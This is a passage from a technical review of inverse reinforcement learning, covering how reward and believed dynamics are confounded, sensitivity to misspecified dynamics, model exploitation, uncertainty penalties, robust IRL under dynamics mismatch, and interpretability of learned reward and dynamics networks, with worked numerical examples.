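A deadline can also help. On the last step before a task ends, an agent has no future to consider beyond the final payoff. If the observer knows that payoff, they can infer differences in immediate reward from the choices on that step. Each earlier step adds one more future move to account for. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this recovers the whole reward up to a constant. The reward must not change as the deadline approaches, and the agent must know when the deadline is.

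The most direct way to learn an agent's beliefs is to study a task with a known reward, as Reddy and colleagues did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of professional tennis servers, whom Anderson and colleagues studied in 2025. It is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The choice of where to serve then reveals what the server believes about the chances of each option. Anderson and colleagues still had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

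The last option is a prior on how accurate the beliefs are, such as BM-IRL's weight $\lambda$. But Theorem 1 implies that an unrestricted reward can compensate for any change in beliefs without fitting the choices any worse. With unlimited data, even a tiny weight would then pull the beliefs all the way to the true dynamics, and the method would never find a mistaken belief. The weight's size can matter in that limit only if something restricts the reward, as in the five-by-five grid, where each cell had a single reward whatever the agent did there.

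### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this would work for an observer trying to infer both an agent's reward and its behavioural model from a single stream of behaviour. The behavioural model is the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and it includes any mistaken beliefs, biases and errors. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as an impossibility theorem, which states that an observer who favours pairs of reward and model that are simple overall will always be left with some degenerate pairs that fail to separate preferences from errors satisfactorily.

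The door example suggests why. "It wants to be in B and understands the controls" is about as simple as "it wants to be in A and has the controls mixed up", and "it wants to do exactly what it does" needs only a description of the behaviour. A true account of a person would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to list both what the person wants and how they go wrong. Favouring overall simplicity therefore tends to count against the true account.

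The theorem shows that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations are not enough to identify an agent's preferences, though it doesn't prove that preferences are unknowable. An observer must also know something about which errors are likely, and that knowledge could come from other data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, fitting the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that this has significant practical challenges. Reddy and colleagues' two-step approach did well, but it first needed tasks with known rewards.

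### How much a small error in the dynamics matters

In practice, an observer's estimate of the dynamics will be slightly wrong. In 2016, Herman and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied how robust IRL is to such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the reward ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the largest possible difference. It shows that if the observer's transition function differs at all from the one behind the behaviour, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. The result covers soft-optimal agents, perfectly optimal ones, and almost any other sensible model of choice.

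A side bet shows how such a small difference can matter so much. Suppose an agent believes that a crossing succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and its reward includes 100 for a success and −400 for a failure. These cancel on average, so the bet doesn't affect the agent's choices. An observer who puts the chance of success at 81 per cent would value the same bet at 5 per attempt, and raising the stakes in proportion can make this error arbitrarily large. The observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether its reward includes such a bet, and so can't use those choices to rule out the error.

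Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery floors. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. They construct two rewards that are equivalent on this grid and both favour moving right. For instance, one might give 1 for landing in any of the three cells on the right, while the other might give −1 for the middle cell and 2 for each diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left for both rewards. On a grid where every move goes exactly as intended, the agent would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

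They found the same sensitivity to a slightly wrong discount factor. The soft-optimal model does tolerate a wrong guess about how random the agent's choices are, because that changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

Both the side bet and the slippery grid, however, need a reward that depends on where an action leads. A reward that depends only on the state and the action, as in most of the methods described so far, cannot contain a side bet. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem may not apply to such rewards, though they warn that the inference may still be fragile.

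For these rewards, Theorem 1 gives the size of the error. If the observer uses an estimate $\hat T$ in place of the agent's beliefs $T$, and keeps the same values $v$, the inferred reward changes by

$$\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{T}[v(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[v(s')]\big)$$

The error is therefore proportional to the mistake in the probabilities and to the differences in value between the possible next states. In the door example, where the values are 2 apart, a mistake of one percentage point changes the reward for going by only 0.018. If the values were 200 apart, the same mistake would change the reward by 1.8, which is more than the log-odds of 1.39 that the observer was trying to explain.

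The theorems describe the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of people's behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. An approximately correct dynamics model may be good enough when no outcome is much better or worse than the rest. Intensive care is a harder case because recovery is so much better than death. A small mistake about how often a treatment kills could easily look like a preference for or against that treatment. Clinicians also seldom give treatments they believe to be dangerous, so the data contain few examples of them.

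## How do the models behave away from their training data?

Demonstrations leave out many situations because an expert mostly shows desired behaviour in desired states. Researchers sometimes widen this gap when they prepare the data. For their robot tests, Wei and colleagues removed every expert run that had ended early, which for Hopper and Walker2d means a fall, and then drew ten of the remaining runs at random. The reward network therefore had no expert falls to learn from.

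Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those in which people later use the model. Zeng and colleagues call it a central challenge for offline IRL, because both the recovered reward and the policy may fail to generalise to new states and actions. Opacity makes such failures harder to spot but doesn't cause them, since SERD's forest tables were faulty even though people could read them.

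### How an error in the dynamics reaches the reward

Training fits the dynamics network to the recorded transitions but does little to constrain its predictions elsewhere. Some of those predictions will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Planning favors the optimistic errors because it selects whatever looks best, a problem researchers call model exploitation. Suppose an agent compares 100 untried routes that are all really worth 10, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2. The agent will take the route with the highest estimate, which will be about 15.

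Errors also build up over an imagined run. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, about 95 per cent of five-step runs are free of such errors, compared with 67 per cent of 40-step runs and 37 per cent of 100-step runs. When Wei and colleagues trained policies with BM-IRL, their joint method, they used five-step imagined runs for HalfCheetah, but Hopper and Walker2d needed 40-step runs. The reward updates used 40-step runs for all three robots, so HalfCheetah's reward depended on predictions much further ahead than its policy did.

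Model exploitation produces a bad policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, and in IRL it also distorts the reward. The reward falls along the overrated route until the imagined agent stops taking it. If the model overestimates the next state's value by 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for the action leading there has to fall by 4.5 to cancel the error.

The imagined behaviour then matches the expert's, so the fit looks good. But in the real environment, where the route isn't overrated, an agent with this reward will avoid it unnecessarily.

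### What the guarantees require

Zeng and colleagues prove that Offline ML-IRL, their two-stage method, doesn't need data on every state and action. The objective they maximise differs from the likelihood by at most

$$\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lVert T(\cdot|s,a)-\hat T(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $C_v$ is a constant that depends on how large the values can get, and the norm sums the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all next states. The average covers only the state-action pairs that the expert visits, so errors elsewhere don't count. With enough transitions for each of these pairs, the fitted reward explains the expert's choices almost as well as the best available reward. The number of transitions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

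This promises less than it seems to. A soft-optimal expert tries every action occasionally, so the pairs it visits include every action in every state it can reach, and the theorem asks for data on all of them. (The average in the formula is less demanding, since rare pairs have little weight.)

The theorem also compares the fitted reward with the best reward for the same learned dynamics and uncertainty penalty. If the dynamics model is wrong about the carpet that Herman's household robot never crossed, the best reward for that model may itself favour walls. The guarantee covers predictions of the expert's choices where the expert goes, and the reward can be wrong even when those predictions are good.

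Wei and colleagues bound the loss in performance instead. If $J$ is the total discounted reward that a policy earns in the real environment, with the entropy bonus included, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert's policy $\pi$ satisfy

$$|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The first term depends on how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions. The second depends on the dynamics:

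- $\epsilon$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned dynamics, over the expert's states and actions.
- $R_{\max}$ is a cap on the size of one step's reward, including the entropy bonus.
- $C$ is a cap on how many times more often the learned policy visits any state and action than the expert does.

The horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because the value of the next state can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and because errors recur at every step.

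The robot tests used $\gamma = 0.99$. Take $C = 1$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. At that accuracy, the model puts at most about 7 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states, on average. The dynamics term is

$$\frac{0.99\times 2\times\sqrt{0.02}}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}800$$

Every return in this example lies between −100 and 100, so two returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is 14 times that maximum, so it excludes no possible difference. The error $\epsilon$ would have to be 200 times smaller, below about 0.00005, for the dynamics term to drop under 200. A shorter horizon helps, but not enough with $\epsilon$ unchanged, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the term is about 25 and the largest possible difference is 20.

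Setting $C = 1$ was also generous, because it means that the learned policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does. If the learned policy goes anywhere the expert never goes, no finite $C$ exists and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem therefore assumes that the learned policy stays where the expert goes, which is what someone worried about distribution shift would want it to prove.

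The methods may still work well, since the simulated robots often ran nearly as well as the expert in tests. But the bound gives no assurance of this at realistic accuracies.

### How badly a model can mislead a planner

Low average error doesn't prevent model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it gives one policy a higher return than another when the reverse is true in the real environment.

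The paper proves that when states and actions are finite, the learned and true dynamics almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The only exceptions are when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical.

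Since almost every model is exploitable in this sense, it is more useful to ask how large a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Rearranging the paper's main bound shows that two policies can be in the wrong order by at most

$$\frac{h(h-1)}{h+1/\delta-1}$$

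in both the model and reality. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 49.7 out of 100. A model that is never off by more than one percentage point can thus prefer a policy that is really worse by half the available return. The bound is tight, so a reversal this large can actually occur, though typical ones may be much smaller.

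This formula is more informative than the bound in Wei and colleagues' theorem, but using it requires knowing more about the model's error. The error $\delta$ is the largest anywhere, including for actions that nobody recorded, so a good fit to expert data can't establish its size. The paper also takes the reward as given. In IRL the reward keeps changing during the fit, and an error that was harmless under one reward may become worth exploiting under the next.

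### Uncertainty penalties and worst-case dynamics

The usual remedy is pessimism about unfamiliar situations. Offline ML-IRL adds an uncertainty penalty $U$ to the reward, while RM-IRL, the simpler of Wei and colleagues' two methods, trains the policy against the worst dynamics that still fit the data. Both methods protect the policy by discouraging the simulated agent from entering situations where the model is unreliable, but their effect on the reward is harder to judge.

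With a penalty $U$, the sum $r + U$ has to fit the expert's behaviour, where $r$ is the learned reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that once the observer fixes the values of the states, behaviour determines one number for each action, which here is $r + U$. If the expert often takes an action with a penalty of −3, the learned reward for that action must be 3 higher than it would be without the penalty. Someone reading the reward would conclude that the expert especially likes this action, when the extra 3 came from the observer's uncertainty.

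One popular penalty makes this worse because it measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. The spread can be large even with plentiful data if an action's outcome is random. An expert who regularly takes a gamble would then appear to enjoy gambling. The same could happen with migrating cells if their movements are very noisy.

The penalty alone may keep the imagined agent away from places the expert never goes, so the household robot's reward needn't favour walls. But if neither the expert nor the imagined agent crosses the carpet, no update directly adjusts the learned reward for driving there, so that reward depends on how the network extrapolates.

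Worst-case dynamics have a similar effect, because in the Bellman equation, lowering the predicted value of the next state by $3/\gamma$ reduces an action's value as much as a penalty of 3 does. The two remedies differ in where they act, since the dynamics update in RM-IRL has to keep fitting the recorded transitions. It therefore has little freedom where data are plentiful, and the reward there should stay closer to its ordinary meaning. An action also doesn't lose value merely because its outcome is random.

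$U$ is a separate function, so a researcher can compute it for any state and see how much of the total it accounts for. The distortion from worst-case dynamics, however, is inside the dynamics network, mixed with what the network learned from the data.

Penalties also depend on recognising unfamiliar situations. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same confident mistake, a penalty based on their disagreement will miss it. The robot tests measured how well the policies performed without comparing the learned rewards with the true ones, so they can't show which remedy is better for inferring rewards.

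### Repairing the dynamics

Correcting the dynamics model itself would protect both the policy and the reward. More data would do this, but demonstrations of near-failures may be dangerous or impossible to collect. *RENEW* instead improves a dynamics model using judgements about which of two imagined transitions looks more realistic. Training makes the preferred transition more probable relative to the other. Most of the comparisons are of transitions from states where an ensemble of models disagrees, since exploitation is most likely there.

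The main repair test used mazes and models pretrained on only 500 transitions per ensemble member. With 1,600 judgements, the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly changed as follows:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

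Choosing the questions carefully can also prevent training from making the model's predictions worse. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on evenly spread questions increased the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043 after 100,000 judgements, apparently because it overwrote what the model had already learned. *RENEW* reduced the error to 0.026.

These results are encouraging, but the worlds were small and simple, and a program that knew the true dynamics made all the judgements. Real people would make mistakes. The maze test measured prediction errors and uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much less a policy would exploit the repaired models. Judgements are also a poor substitute for data when data are available. Learning from scratch took around a million judgements to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

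The approach relies on people's ability to spot obvious violations of physics, such as an object passing through a wall. A clinician might notice an impossible change in a patient's blood pressure. It is much less clear that a biologist could tell which of two imagined changes in a cell's velocity and enzyme levels was more realistic.

### Tests with changed dynamics

Even an accurate dynamics model describes only the environment that produced the data. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose environment has different dynamics from the expert's. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state and tries to match those frequencies in its own environment. An observer who infers a reward inside an inaccurate simulator faces the same mismatch. Viano and colleagues use rewards that depend only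 on the state, because the best action for reaching a goal changes with the dynamics.

A small example from the paper shows how the standard method can fail when the learner's environment differs from the expert's. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a good state, worth 1 per step from then on, and the other to a bad state, worth −1 per step. The expert always picks the good action, but in its environment that action leads to the bad state 10 per cent of the time. In the learner's environment, the good action always works. To match the expert's outcomes, the standard method has to pick the bad action 10 per cent of the time, as if the expert had chosen it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives an expected discounted return of 79.2 instead of 99.

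During training, the paper's robust method adds an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. If the opponent has control 10 per cent of the time, its moves account for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can then always choose the good action, and earns the full 99. But this result depends on knowing the size of the mismatch. If the opponent has control only 5 per cent of the time, the learner earns 88.6.

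Viano and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much the standard method can lose:

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T^L(\cdot|s,a)-T^E(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1$$

where $T^L$ and $T^E$ are the learner's and the expert's dynamics. They call this bound tight and cite the example as proof. In the example, though, the bound is 1,980 and the loss is 19.8. The loss does grow in proportion to the mismatch, as the bound does, but it has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

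They then compared the methods in four grid worlds with simple rewards and a fifth that used a neural network for the reward. Between 0 and 20 per cent of moves sent the agent to a random cell in the expert's version, and 0, 5 or 10 per cent did in the learner's. In the plotted results, the standard method's return fell roughly in a straight line as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust method's return stayed closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward, but was sometimes slightly lower than the standard method's when the expert's environment had little noise.

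The strength of the opponent also mattered. In a test with the learner's noise at 5 per cent, an opponent in control 5 per cent of the time prevented the decline until the expert's noise passed 10 per cent. An opponent in control 10 per cent of the time prevented it until the expert's noise passed 15 per cent. The main comparison reports results for the best-performing of four strengths, which a user couldn't identify without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

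All these tests scored policies. Viano and colleagues also considered inferring a reward in one environment and reusing it in another, but decided not to rely on this because an observer who doesn't know the expert's dynamics could infer a different reward in each candidate environment and couldn't tell which reward reflected the expert's intentions.

Zeng and colleagues trained a reward network on medium-expert data, then used it to label the medium-replay transitions and trained a new policy on them. This policy did about as well as the full method run on the medium-replay data, which had scored 2,890 on Hopper, 9,383 on HalfCheetah and 4,093 on Walker2d when given ten expert runs.

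For comparison, the whole method scored 11,276 on HalfCheetah with the medium-expert data. The reward learned from those better data apparently didn't close the gap, which suggests that a lack of good transitions limited the new policy more than any flaw in the reward did. But each robot's physics was the same in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't test changed dynamics. The new policy also came from MOPO, an algorithm that adds its own uncertainty penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave with the learned reward alone.

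## What can be read from inside the learned networks?

Most tests so far scored a policy without examining the networks behind it. Anyone who has trained a network can inspect every weight, but the weights alone explain little. The reward network in BM-IRL, the joint method of Wei and colleagues, has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers, and none has to correspond to anything a person could name.

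A learned network can be opaque in three ways. A researcher may not know which inputs matter, for example whether the learned reward for Hopper depends on the robot's speed or its height. They may not know what the internal quantities represent, such as whether some pattern of activity in the middle layers means "about to fall". They also may not know why training produced these weights when others would have fitted the data equally well.

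These gaps matter more in some parts of an IRL model than in others. A reward network outputs a number with no physical unit, and there is usually no measurement to compare it with. Most of the dynamics networks described so far predict measurable things such as joint angles, so researchers can check the outputs without following the calculation. MPAIL2 is an exception because it predicts a compressed list of numbers with no assigned meaning. An ensemble takes more work to interpret, because each of its networks may reach the same prediction in a different way. The policy's outputs are easy to compare with recorded choices, but each one depends on both the reward and the dynamics.

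### Which inputs drive a reward

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied three tools to reward networks. A gradient saliency map shows how much a slight change in each input would change the reward. An occlusion map shows how the reward changes when a researcher blurs each region of an image in turn. Counterfactual inputs are situations that a researcher makes up to test a guess about the network.

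In Michaud and colleagues' simplest test, an agent moved through a small grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. The network received images from before and after each move, and the saliency map showed that its output depended almost entirely on the second image. This was odd, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the second image alone doesn't show where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to return 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

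Counterfactual images confirmed the guess. When the goal was deleted from the image, the network returned nearly 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals, it returned nearly 0 even when the agent reached one of them, and with many goals it returned a negative number.

The network would reward an agent for destroying the goal, if the environment allowed that. But in a version of the grid with two goals, where the network's outputs were badly wrong, a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because moving onto a goal still raised the output slightly. The tools had exposed a real flaw but couldn't show whether it would affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs without changing which policies are optimal, while swapping the rewards of the two best states changes the outputs only a little and may change the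 policy completely.

The result was similar for the video game Seaquest. The network's output depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predicted rewards became noisy, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

These networks learned by regression on the true reward, which is easier than IRL. A network trained only on demonstrations has more ways to go wrong, and the researcher has no true reward to use in working out what a saliency map should have shown.

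### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a network may have learned a needlessly complicated version of a simple one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the simplest equivalent version and plot that instead. They use the same kind of shaping terms as Zhan and colleagues, which leave the ranking of policies unchanged whatever the dynamics:

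$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Jenner and Gleave choose the $\Phi$ that makes $r'$ either mostly zero or as smooth as possible over time.

The method worked well when the researchers had added the complications themselves. In a 10 by 10 grid, they disguised a reward of 1 at the goal with shaping terms, including random ones, and the method recovered something close to the original reward each time.

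Simplification worked much less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained some networks on comparisons between pairs of behaviours and others on demonstrations, using adversarial IRL. The rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy after simplification, though the goal became somewhat easier to see. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these networks had not learned a disguised version of the true reward.

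The leftover noise may still be harmless in the training environment. Some of it may work like Skalse and Abate's side bets, which don't affect choices as long as that environment's dynamics stay fixed. Shaping can't remove these side bets. A wider set of simplifications could, but the simplified reward would then be equivalent to the original only under those dynamics.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists other approaches, including learning the reward as a decision tree or training a tree to imitate the network. It warns that these readable forms can reduce performance, and instead explains the original network with counterfactual examples.

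### Newer work on reward models

Much of the recent work on interpreting learned rewards is about reward models for language models. These are learned from people's preferences between answers rather than from an agent's actions in an environment. The same tools may work on rewards learned from demonstrations, though some only work on text inputs.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every possible one-token answer to a question instead of choosing examples. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The question was about the greatest thing ever, and ten reward models scored up to about 256,000 answers each. Models with similar training ranked the answers very differently, even when they came from the same developer. Similar objectives evidently didn't lead to one reward, which bears on why training arrives at one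 reward rather than another. An exhaustive test is possible for a small grid but not for a robot such as Hopper, whose state has 11 numbers. Trying ten values of each would mean testing 100 billion states.

Two other projects try to name the internal quantities using a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features related to safety inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features. People can name these features by reading the text that activates them, but a feature that responds to a combination of joint velocities would be harder to name.

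A named feature may also have little effect on the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two ways of ranking the components of a reward model. The first used each component's contribution to the final score, which is a weighted sum and so splits exactly into one contribution per component. The second used each component's causal effect, measured by swapping its activity between a preferred answer and a rejected one and recording how the score changed. Across about 695 pairs of answers per model, the average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

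Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate when a component's activity changes. Whether or not that explanation is right, the same problem could arise in IRL, where a reward network may also end in a weighted sum. The exact breakdown of an output shows how the network added it up, but a researcher still has to intervene to learn what would change it.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A scientist would like to know whether a dynamics network predicts well because it has learned the real mechanism. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planetary orbits, where the mechanism is known, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

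The usual way to look for a mechanism is probing, which means training a small model to predict some quantity, such as force, from the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues point out that several different descriptions of the state may be predictable from the same activity, and that a probe can't show which one the network uses.

They looked instead at how the network generalised from a little new information. They trained it further to predict the size of the gravitational force, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that would reproduce its predictions from the two masses and the distance. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve the distance. As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities,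 and the same search found Newton's law all five times.

Further training changes a network, so this test shows what the network learns easily and is weaker evidence about what it contained before. The test does show that a network can predict this accurately without having found the law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why training had gone that way. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they probed for the forces and for the shape of the orbit:

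| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions seems to compute a force, as Newton would, while the one given 100 seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. The scores of 0.9 support Vafa and colleagues' warning about probes, because a fair estimate of the force can be decoded even from the network that apparently relies on ellipses.

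The networks with longer histories also predicted better, so someone choosing a model by accuracy would have picked one that had learned the ellipse. Wei and colleagues chose their dynamics networks by accuracy on held-out transitions. The choice matters for IRL, which requires predicting what would have followed an action the agent didn't take. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its ellipse, and a model that continues the old curve predicts the wrong path.

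Offline ML-IRL and BM-IRL avoid this shortcut because their dynamics networks take only the current state and action as input. The networks could still learn rules that hold only in the recorded states.

### Finding the state and missing the dynamics

Probes also can't show how well a network predicts the future, because they only test whether it represents the present correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They planned with the true simulator and added noise only to its transitions, and the reward fell even though a probe still recovered the state perfectly.

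They then studied three systems that learn dynamics in compressed, or latent, form. For their main measure, latent rollout consistency, they ran the learned dynamics forward and compared the result with the network's encoding of what really happened. A faithful model scores 100 per cent. None of the three solved its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

Velocity was a large part of the problem when the systems learned from images. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that no encoder can recover velocity from a single sharp image unless position already determines it. In the experiments, two systems limited to one frame had velocity errors about 30 per cent larger than a control with shuffled answers. Huang and colleagues defined a cancer cell's state by its velocity, so an encoder given one frame of their film at a time would miss the state.

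In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more faithful model. Their encoder receives three frames, and their dynamics network predicts the latent state's rate of change instead of the next state. They train on predictions many steps ahead, without rewards. The comparison below uses image inputs. Rollout consistency is measured one second ahead, and agreement between runs is how well separately trained encoders match after a linear adjustment.

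| System | Rollout consistency | Agreement between runs | Pendulum score | Reacher score | CartPole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 87.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 99.5% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 95.5% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The scores are out of 1,000, and the percentages are averages over the three tasks. TD-MPC2 performed well on every task even though its predictions were very poor. World2vec predicted well but failed at CartPole. LeWM learned almost the same representation in every run, but the dynamics in that representation were useless, so agreement between runs is not evidence that a model is right.

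### Equations from a latent model

Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the dynamics network with an equation. They wrote the rate of change as a weighted sum of simple terms, such as $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ and $z_2^2$, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They tried this on 71 chaotic systems whose variables they scrambled into 50-dimensional observations. The equations performed about as well as a neural network. The median $R^2$ between the recovered and true states rose from about 0.7 with no noise in the systems to about 0.97 with the most noise, because noise makes the states vary in every direction.

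This is the most promising attempt here to read dynamics out of a learned model, but the scientist's job would be harder. The systems had no actions or rewards. Schmidt and colleagues published an equation for only one system, which they chose from the ten with the best rollout consistency because its coefficients agreed best between runs. They aligned the equation with the true states to write it in familiar variables. A biologist who doesn't know the true states would get an equation in unknown mixtures of them.

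### Reading the policy

Tools for interpreting policies are older and more varied. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) divides the credit for an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions among the features it observes. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. Saliency maps are also common, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that the explanations people draw from them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses, much as Michaud and colleagues did.

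Even a perfect explanation of a policy doesn't settle the main question of IRL, which is what the agent finds rewarding. If temperature strongly affects how a worm turns, the worm may like certain temperatures or may expect them to lead to food. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that a policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model of the world. P-learning, the method of Letcher and colleagues, uses a similar idea to extract dynamics from an agent's $Q$ values.

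### Why the reward and the dynamics must be read together

In a joint model, someone could read the reward network perfectly and still misunderstand the agent, because the dynamics network may carry part of the explanation. The policy and Bellman equations show how the two combine. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \big[R(s,a)-R(s,b)\big] + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')|s,a]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')|s,b]\big)$$

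The square bracket comes from the reward network. The rest depends on where the dynamics network predicts each action will lead. Applied to the agent that leaves state A through a door 80 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

| Believed dynamics | Reward for going minus staying | Future value of going minus staying | Log-odds of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door always opens | −0.41 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
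| Door opens half the time | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.39 |

A plot of the reward alone would show only the first of the two middle columns, and the sign of that column depends on the believed dynamics. A researcher who reports both columns at least shows how much of the explanation depends on those dynamics, and can compare them with any recorded transitions.

In Wei and colleagues' five-by-five grid, the reward learned with a weak prior, read alone, would have made the expert's aim look vague, because impossible diagonal moves in the learned dynamics accounted for part of its behaviour. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider raise the possibility that, in the systems they tested, the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that compensates for errors in the explicit dynamics model. If so, reading the dynamics network alone would also be misleading.

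Simplifying the reward can hide the problem further. Many IRL rewards depend only on the state and action, so to keep a shaped reward in that form, a researcher has to average $\Phi(s')$ over the learned dynamics. In the door example with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=2$, an agent that believes the door always opens has a reward of −2.02 for going from A, which shaping turns into $-2.02+0.9\times2=-0.22$. An agent that believes the door opens half the time has a reward of −1.12, which shaping turns into $-1.12+0.9\times1=-0.22$. The other three rewards also come out the same in both models, so the two agents would have identical reward plots despite their different beliefs and wants.

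Plotting the shaped reward separately for each outcome avoids this. The shaped reward for a successful attempt is −0.22 in the first model and 0.68 in the second. For a failed attempt, it is −2.02 in the first and −1.12 in the second.

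## How can an inferred reward be checked without opening the network?

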